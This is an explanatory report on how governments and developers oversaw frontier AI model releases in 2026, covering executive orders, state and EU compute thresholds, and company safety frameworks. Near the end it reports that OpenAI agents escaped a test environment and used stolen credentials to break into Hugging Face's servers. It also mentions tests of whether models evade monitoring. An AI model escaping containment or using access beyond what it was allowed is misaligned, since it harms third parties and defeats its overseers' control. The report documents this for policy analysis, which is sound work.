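# Government oversight of frontier AI model releases in the United States and allied countries in 2026

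## What governments oversee when a model is released, and which bodies do it

Government oversight of frontier AI releases consists of the laws, agreements, requests and orders that public authorities use to learn about the most capable AI models, test them, hold them back or force their withdrawal. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that roughly matches or exceeds the capability of the best existing models. The term is relative, so the list of companies developing frontier models changes. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, identifies the American leaders in 2026 as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop such models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

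Congress has passed no law on when a frontier model may be released. Federal agencies have instead relied on agreements and requests, and on powers that Congress created for other purposes, chiefly export control. California, New York and the European Union have passed their own laws.

### The kinds of release

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine state, international and industry schemes for frontier AI, explains that training sets these weights and that they determine how the network turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer, so a developer can take back a release only if the weights have stayed under its control.

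A developer's staff use a model before any outsider sees it, and the developer can end this internal use at any time. Theft is one danger even at this stage, because anyone who copies the weights has the whole model. Of the nine schemes CSIS compared, all except Anthropic's proposal call for security measures against theft.

A limited release goes only to named or vetted users. American officials call these users "trusted partners", meaning organisations that the developer, the government or both have chosen to use the model before the public can. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026 for defensive security work.

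General release usually means hosted access. The model stays on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface without access to its weights. The developer keeps control of the safeguards, which are the training, filters and account checks meant to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. It can tighten a filter, close an account or switch the model off. It can also offer different versions to different people. For example, the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5.

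Switching off a hosted model stops further use but does not undo what users have already done. Someone who used the model to find a security flaw in a widely used operating system still knows about the flaw after access ends, and the only remedy is to patch the software. This is a strong reason to act before release when a model's main danger is finding such flaws.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone can copy them, run the model on private machines and retrain it until its safeguards no longer hold. When the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, American government testers could only assess a model already in circulation. NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards and measurement institute, lists that assessment among its publications, along with an April 2026 evaluation of another open-weight Chinese model,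 DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Four things a government can do

A government can oversee a model's release by demanding information, testing the model, delaying or narrowing the release, or ordering a withdrawal. The basis for each of these may be a law, a contract or only a request, and the developer's ability to refuse depends largely on which it is.

Disclosure requirements have more legal backing than other forms of oversight. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Developers must also report serious incidents, within 72 hours under New York's law. According to a CSIS comparison, the European Union's AI Act covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law. No US federal statute imposes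 similar requirements, so the federal government relies largely on what developers agree to share.

In both the United States and Britain, government testing of models depends on agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside NIST, tests models under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has also run joint tests with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Developers that have not signed an agreement have no obligation to either body. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major models before and after public release but did not provide for public transparency about the results. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European AI Office evaluate a model without the developer's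 consent.

American states have mostly stayed out of testing. Legislators in California and New York each drafted a bill requiring developers to hire an outside evaluator, then removed the requirement. CSIS found that under the final versions, developers only have to disclose whether they used one. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which was approved in 2026.

The US government has so far relied on requests to delay model releases. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026, but instead began with a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was "at the request of the US government". According to an analysis in Just Security, a national security law journal, the administration would need an existing statute or a new one from Congress to make a delay compulsory, and courts would quickly block an attempt to impose one without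 that authority.

It is less clear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and the Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note. OpenAI's own statements establish only that the government asked and the company complied, but the timing makes it reasonable to infer that the company felt pressure to agree.

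A government needs a legal basis to order a company to withdraw a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company took both down. The EU's AI Act gives European authorities the power to order a withdrawal. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found no such requirement in newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

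Governments can also influence AI companies by setting conditions on what they buy, though a company can refuse the conditions and forgo the sale. In June 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, was considering privacy and security conditions for AI contractors. It also has an agreement with CAISI on evaluating models during procurement.

### From Biden's reporting duty to the turn of 2026

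The first federal duty on frontier developers came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president require information from industry for national defence. The order also provided for rules on cloud companies. It gave no agency the power to block a model's release.

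President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute, the Biden-era government body that tested models, as CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement, referring to what he called censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. Testing continued. Anthropic and OpenAI had been submitting models voluntarily since 2024, and that arrangement did not depend on Biden's reporting duty.

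For the rest of 2025 the administration focused on removing rules. Its July AI Action Plan criticized "red tape and onerous regulation", and a December order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But the plan also called for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models.

The administration changed course because of models that could find software flaws on their own. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly identified thousands of vulnerabilities across the major operating systems, and in the weeks after its limited release in April 2026, officials began to discuss reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said they were studying an order under which models with serious security implications would be released only after a process had proven them safe. By 5 May, Axios' *New frontier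 of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as "preparing to become a gatekeeper". Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI that month. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary federal review.

Some observers saw the order as a return to Biden's policy. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for a free-market institute while the order was still a proposal, called the plan "remarkably similar, and arguably more intrusive". The trade publication PPC Land described the signed order as a full circle. The two policies are only partly alike. Biden's policy required developers to give the government information about models above a certain size. Trump's review is voluntary, applies to models based on their hacking ability, and involves giving the government the model itself before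 other trusted partners get it. The Congressional Research Service also notes a shift in purpose, from AI safety towards security against attack.

### Who holds which power

Executive Order 14409 divides the federal work among several agencies. Its central term, "covered frontier model," means a model that the director of the National Security Agency finds to exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability. The table is current as of early December 2026.

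| Body | Power over a release | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency | Its director decides which models are covered frontier models; helps run the classified tests | Executive Order 14409; developers take part voluntarily |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in Homeland Security | Helps design the tests and the review; issues binding security directives to civilian federal agencies, not to developers | Executive Order 14409; federal information-security law for the directives |
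| Treasury Department | Helps lead the design of the review; leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the finding and patching of software flaws | Executive Order 14409; voluntary for companies |
| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Advises on the threshold and the review | Executive Order 14409; no power to compel developers |
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Runs unclassified tests before and after release | Agreements with each developer |
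| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department | Can require a licence before foreigners get access to a model, and so stop that access | Export control law; binding |
| California: Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | Collect incident reports and seek fines; cannot block a release | SB 53; binding |
| New York: Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | Collect incident reports and seek fines | RAISE Act; binding from January 2027 |
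| European AI Office, in the European Commission | Can demand information, evaluate a model, and require its restriction or withdrawal, with fines | EU AI Act; binding for models on the EU market |
| UK AISI | Tests models before and after release | Agreements with developers; no statutory power |

In September 2026 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). CAISI has been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older name is still more familiar. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the center's agreements with developers as voluntary and its evaluations as unclassified.

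BIS is the only American federal body in the table that can compel a developer to cut off access, and Executive Order 14409 does not mention it. The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) contains a clause against mandatory licensing, but that clause governs only the section on frontier models. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority, and a third denies companies any right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department turned to export control ten days after the signing, using a power that the order had neither granted nor limited. The Center for American Progress calls the department's move a "stark contradiction" of the order. The move is hard to reconcile with the order as policy, but the order's wording did not forbid it.

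Influence within the government has not closely followed the formal division of work. Axios' *AI+ Government* (18 June 2026) reported that Lutnick had signed the export letter to Anthropic, but that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee testing, had been the contact when Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic's safety. CAISI and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were each holding technical meetings. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent's side complained that Cairncross was too slow. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom PPC Land cites, offers staffing as a reason for the Treasury's prominence, since it may be one of the few departments that still has its cybersecurity staff after large cuts elsewhere.

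In October Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its announced task is outreach to groups including consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The agencies finished the details of the voluntary tests by early August. A White House official confirmed this to Reuters but did not immediately explain how the government would measure models or report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covers, among other things.

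## Working out which rules a model falls under

Most rules for frontier models, unlike the unpublished federal framework, depend on numbers that a developer already has. The main one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. American state laws also use the developer's revenue, so that the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them. Executive Order 14409 uses neither number and relies instead on a classified test of hacking ability.

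### The thresholds in the legal texts

The European Union has the lowest thresholds. According to CSIS, the AI Act's basic duties, on technical documentation and copyright, begin at 10^23 operations, and the heavier ones begin at 10^25. Under Article 51 of the act, a model above 10^25 counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise. The European AI Office can also apply the heavier duties to a model below that threshold by designating it. Under the act's recitals, the total includes computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating synthetic data.

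California's threshold is ten times higher. The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, which developers usually apply after a model has learned to predict text.

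A company becomes a "frontier developer" in California as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so the law can cover it before the model exists. The definition refers to computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use, so on a natural reading, a start-up that lightly retrains another company's very large model is not a frontier developer.

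Under SB 53, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers owe additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but a smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations still has to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reads the state laws the same way, but CSIS misreads the revenue threshold as a condition for being covered at all. CSIS also dates SB 53 from January 2027, whereas the National Law Review lists the law's obligations as already in effect.

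New York copied these definitions almost word for word. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and the same rule on later training. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Illinois's SB 315 also uses the 10^26 threshold. The governor signed it on 6 July, and most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

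South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies safety duties to AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a threshold. The act leaves the threshold to an enforcement decree, which sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations.

Legislators have tried other formulas. California's vetoed SB 1047 combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million, and set lower thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuned models. An early version of New York's bill covered models made by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) if the computing cost at least $5 million. CSIS connects that clause with concern over DeepSeek, whose R1 model was cheap and capable. New York dropped the clause, and CSIS suggests that legislators realized other techniques might also produce small, powerful models. In Congress, the draft Great American AI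 Act keeps the 10^26 threshold but would exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less.

### A worked example

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, using a standard approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, each weight takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to calculate how each weight should change takes about twice as many operations, or four more. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so for those the formula counts only "active" parameters, the ones that process a given token.

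Take a model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 60 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

| Rule | Threshold | Revenue line | Does later training count? | In force | Is the example model caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10^23 | None | Yes | August 2025 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, heavier duties | 10^25, or designation | None | Yes | August 2025 | Yes |
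| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | $500 million, for additional duties | Yes | January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | $500 million, for additional duties | Yes | January 2027 | No |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | None for the safety duties | The act counts cumulative compute | January 2026 | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Classified cyber score | None | Compute is irrelevant | June 2026 | Only the NSA can tell |

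The developer's revenue does not affect any of these answers. Even a company with $50 billion in revenue would not have to publish a transparency report for this model under California or New York law, because the model is not a frontier model under either law.

The answer could change later, though. The model's training is 2.8 × 10^25 operations short of the American threshold, a gap equal to about 39% of the operations already used. A long course of reinforcement learning could close that gap, even after the first release, because both states count later modifications. A developer near the threshold therefore has to keep a running total across every stage of training.

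Some real models may be close to this example. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models might have about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per active parameter, which implies 27 trillion tokens and about 7.3 × 10^25 operations. Nesov's earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 operations would have put the same models well over California's threshold.

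Part of the revision concerns number formats. The statutes count operations regardless of precision, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts the same as multiplying two 16-bit numbers. By Nesov's figures, chips usually do 8-bit work twice as fast, and Nvidia's Rubin chips do it 4.4 times as fast. The same machines running for the same number of weeks could therefore put a model above or below the threshold, depending on which format its developer chose.

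### What Anthropic's disclosure does to the compute test

Nesov was responding to a disclosure of 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. According to backslashN, who cites a clarification on Twitter, the figure includes reinforcement learning. If Kaplan had meant only the first stage of training, the later stages might have put the models over the legal threshold.

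A model can be among the best in the world and still not be a "frontier model" in California. Anthropic may well be a large frontier developer because of some bigger model, since "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable could be among them. But SB 53's requirements for a framework and transparency reports apply only to frontier models, so anything Anthropic publishes about a Claude model below the threshold is voluntary under that law.

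Few models exceeded the American threshold even before this. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models exceeded 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and that around fifteen fell between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that the state laws would in practice apply to two companies, xAI and OpenAI. Those counts are based on outside estimates, which Kaplan's post suggests have tended to be too high.

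GPT-4.5 also shows how loosely compute tracks ability. It is one of the three models over the line, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, while OpenAI's o3, which is not among the three, scored 149 (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). The comparison is rough because the index results come from different test configurations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Still, twelve points is a wide gap on an index where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are ten points apart.

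Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms. If that is right, a fixed threshold will miss more models each year. Nesov illustrates this with guessed figures. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the methods that arrived in 2026 make training about three times as efficient, an equally capable model would now need only 10^26. Another round of such gains would put such a model below the American threshold.

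Europe's threshold of 10^25 is more likely to cover these models, since a model under 10^26 can still be well over 10^25. Nesov's revised guess for Opus is about seven times the European threshold. The disclosure does not guarantee coverage, because many of the Claude models used "considerably less" than 10^26, but the AI Office can designate any that fall below 10^25, a power the American states lack.

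When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it targeted. A year later, legislators deliberately limited SB 53 to models above a compute threshold. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025) records that late amendments excluded models below the threshold, raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators made these changes to meet opponents' concerns. The act's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may need further legislation.

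### Why legislators might keep a compute line anyway

SB 53 contains a fair standard for judging any threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and it must favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify.

Compute does very well on the first two. A company planning a large training run has to budget for chips and electricity, and the formula above needs only two inputs, so the company knows months ahead whether it must prepare a safety framework. The test also exempts companies that could never afford such a run, which was one of the legislature's stated aims.

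Compute thresholds are harder to verify than their usual defence suggests. An inspector with access to training logs or cloud bills could check a model's total compute far more easily than test its abilities, but the public has no such access and almost no other way to check. According to the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), a writer learned that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model only because Anthropic responded to an article the writer had published. Nesov's fourfold revision also shows how much outsiders depend on what companies choose to reveal.

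### The opposite faults of a secret capability test

Executive Order 14409 avoids the efficiency problem because its threshold is based on what a model can do rather than how much training it took. A small model that took little training but is very good at breaking into computers would be covered. Keeping the test secret also has some justification, since a developer that knew the test could train a model to score just under the threshold, and a detailed test of hacking ability might itself help attackers.

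However, the test does badly against California's criteria. A developer cannot work out before training whether a model will be covered, because there is nothing yet to measure. It can ask the government about a model under development, but the order's text in the Federal Register provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate", so it may receive a decision without the reasoning. Nobody outside the classified process can verify the decision or notice if the threshold changes. The test is also narrow. A model that gave expert help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although the state laws would cover it if its compute were high enough.

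Publishing the test would fix only part of this problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a true scale, on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, and that every benchmark measures something related to capability but not identical to it. A legal threshold can work without a true scale, because it only has to separate the models above it from those below. The gap between benchmarks and capability is more serious, because a model may score low on the chosen tasks and still be dangerous at others that the test's designers did not think of.

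In late 2026, AI companies discussed a measure that falls between compute and capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. He proposed the limits to slow development, not to define who falls under a law, but the measure would also appeal to legislators because it reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an independent evaluation group, who called the measure "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason.

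The pretraining loss test has a serious gap. It would miss improvements from reinforcement learning, which don't change that loss, while California's compute count at least includes the work behind them. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly identical losses, by the figures in Faisal's account, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Developers could also manipulate the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text poorly and so look weaker than it was. Kaplan prefers to combine a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check all three.

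Of the rules now in force, the European arrangement comes closest to answering both sets of objections. Most developers can tell in advance from a public compute threshold whether they are covered, and the AI Office can also designate capable models that fall below it. This leaves some uncertainty for developers below the threshold. California could adopt a similar approach, though not quickly. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the Department of Technology's first recommendations as due by 1 January 2027, and the department can only advise. Changing the definition of a frontier model would take a new act of the Legislature.

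## Developers' voluntary safety commitments, and when they become binding

Developers have usually made safety commitments about their frontier models, whether or not a legal threshold covers those models. They made the earliest commitments to governments, and later put more detailed ones into safety frameworks that they write and revise themselves.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into three groups. Two were about product safety. Companies would have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming),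 and would share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. Two more, on security, were to protect unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The other four were about public trust, and ranged from marking AI-generated content to publishing each model's abilities and limits.

The first signatories' commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The September version covered models more powerful than each signatory's own best model, so it also applied to companies behind the frontier. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and they remained in place after Biden's executive order ended.

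None of the eight specified what a company would do if red-teaming found something it could not fix. But at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in May 2024, twenty companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also agreed to publish safety frameworks, and eight of the twenty had not done so. Three of those eight were the Chinese signatories, including Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

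### The three leading frameworks

The current documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability that triggers action | Helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons; standing in for world-leading weapons experts; sabotage in high-stakes settings; automating AI research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | "Critical" levels in areas such as weapons, hacking and AI research, with earlier "tracked" levels in some of them |
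| Action promised | Filters, account checks and weight security against weapons misuse; regular public risk reports | At High, adequate safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well | Assessment and proportionate safeguards at tracked levels; stronger security and a formal safety argument at critical levels |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | Google's internal governance bodies |

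Anthropic has changed its policy the most. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

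Anthropic still firmly promises to delay if it is ahead of its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. A company in a close race will rarely have that evidence. In other cases, Anthropic may go ahead and explain why. If the explanation relies heavily on the risks that rivals would create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve.

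The AI research threshold is also hard to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of the second test, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold combined gain. Doubled speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out took more subjective judgement than it would like.

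To offset the weaker promise, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and roughly once a year it hires an outsider to check whether it followed its own procedures. It must get an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the report. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request a review.

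OpenAI loosened its framework earlier, in April 2025. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Under the new version, Fortune (2025) reported, it would release high-risk models with adequate safeguards and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival already had a similar one on the market. The first change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. The second makes OpenAI's standard depend on what its least careful competitor releases. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that before adjusting its requirements it would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

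Critics also thought it would be hard to hold OpenAI to the new text. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that it never specifies how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The framework did prompt a quick disclosure in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

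*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, identifies two recent changes that tighten the company's framework. Google DeepMind now assesses some risks once they become significant, without waiting for a critical level. It has also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its main security standard has to withstand.

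### How a promise gains legal force

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same once it takes effect. The state can seek a fine if a developer violates its framework. Developers write their own frameworks and can change them, provided they publish the changes.

Anthropic and OpenAI both set out their legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and covers California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to address SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. A state prosecutor would probably have to rely on the legal document, so a company could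 weaken its better-known voluntary policy without changing what the state can enforce.

The document a developer writes to meet legal requirements can be stricter than its voluntary commitments. In 2025 OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and relied on its terms of service and monitoring to address that risk. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation, as well as for hacking, weapons and loss of control. The European code lists the same four risks, which is most likely why the framework covers manipulation.

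Signing that code is voluntary, but regulators accept adherence to it as evidence that a developer is complying with the AI Act. A signatory that departs from the code has to prove compliance some other way.

An agreement with a testing institute can turn a general promise of outside red-teaming into specific terms on access and confidentiality. How binding the agreement is depends on its wording, and outsiders cannot enforce it whatever it says. The American institute's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, were memoranda of understanding, which usually record intentions without creating duties a court would enforce.

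A company may also make promises to get a restriction lifted, as Anthropic did with the Commerce Department after the June 2026 export order. The department can enforce such promises by imposing the restriction again.

The newest commitments, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, have none of these supports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text on 29 September 2026, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and an independent board to oversee safety. At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord leaves room for future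 laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

### Whether companies keep their promises

The most detailed evidence concerns the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues turned into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and awarded a point wherever they found enough evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places.

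Companies scored lowest on the three questions about protecting their model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) therefore earned about 8 of their 15 possible points between them, so even the companies with the most valuable weights could show only about half of what they had promised.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which does not prove that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some of the eleven companies also build few models of their own. The scores could also be too high, because the researchers accepted companies' own descriptions of their conduct as evidence. The study cannot establish how much of this the companies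 would have done without the commitments. It recommends that future signatories publish a report after about six months on what they did to meet each one.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the paper acknowledges may be natural in so young a field. It raises greater concern about vague wording, which makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it kept its word. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework has not solved this problem. The company writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

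Some frameworks contain no promise to halt development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, found conditions for halting development plans in eight of twelve company policies. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, so fewer than half had put in writing when they would halt.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had run a round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It judged the added risk minimal, and then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. It deserves credit for publishing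 both the failures and the success, but it assessed its own performance in each case.

### The OpenAI dismissals and contact with outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can check what a company says about itself only with help from people inside the company. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely those people can talk.

In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. It brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

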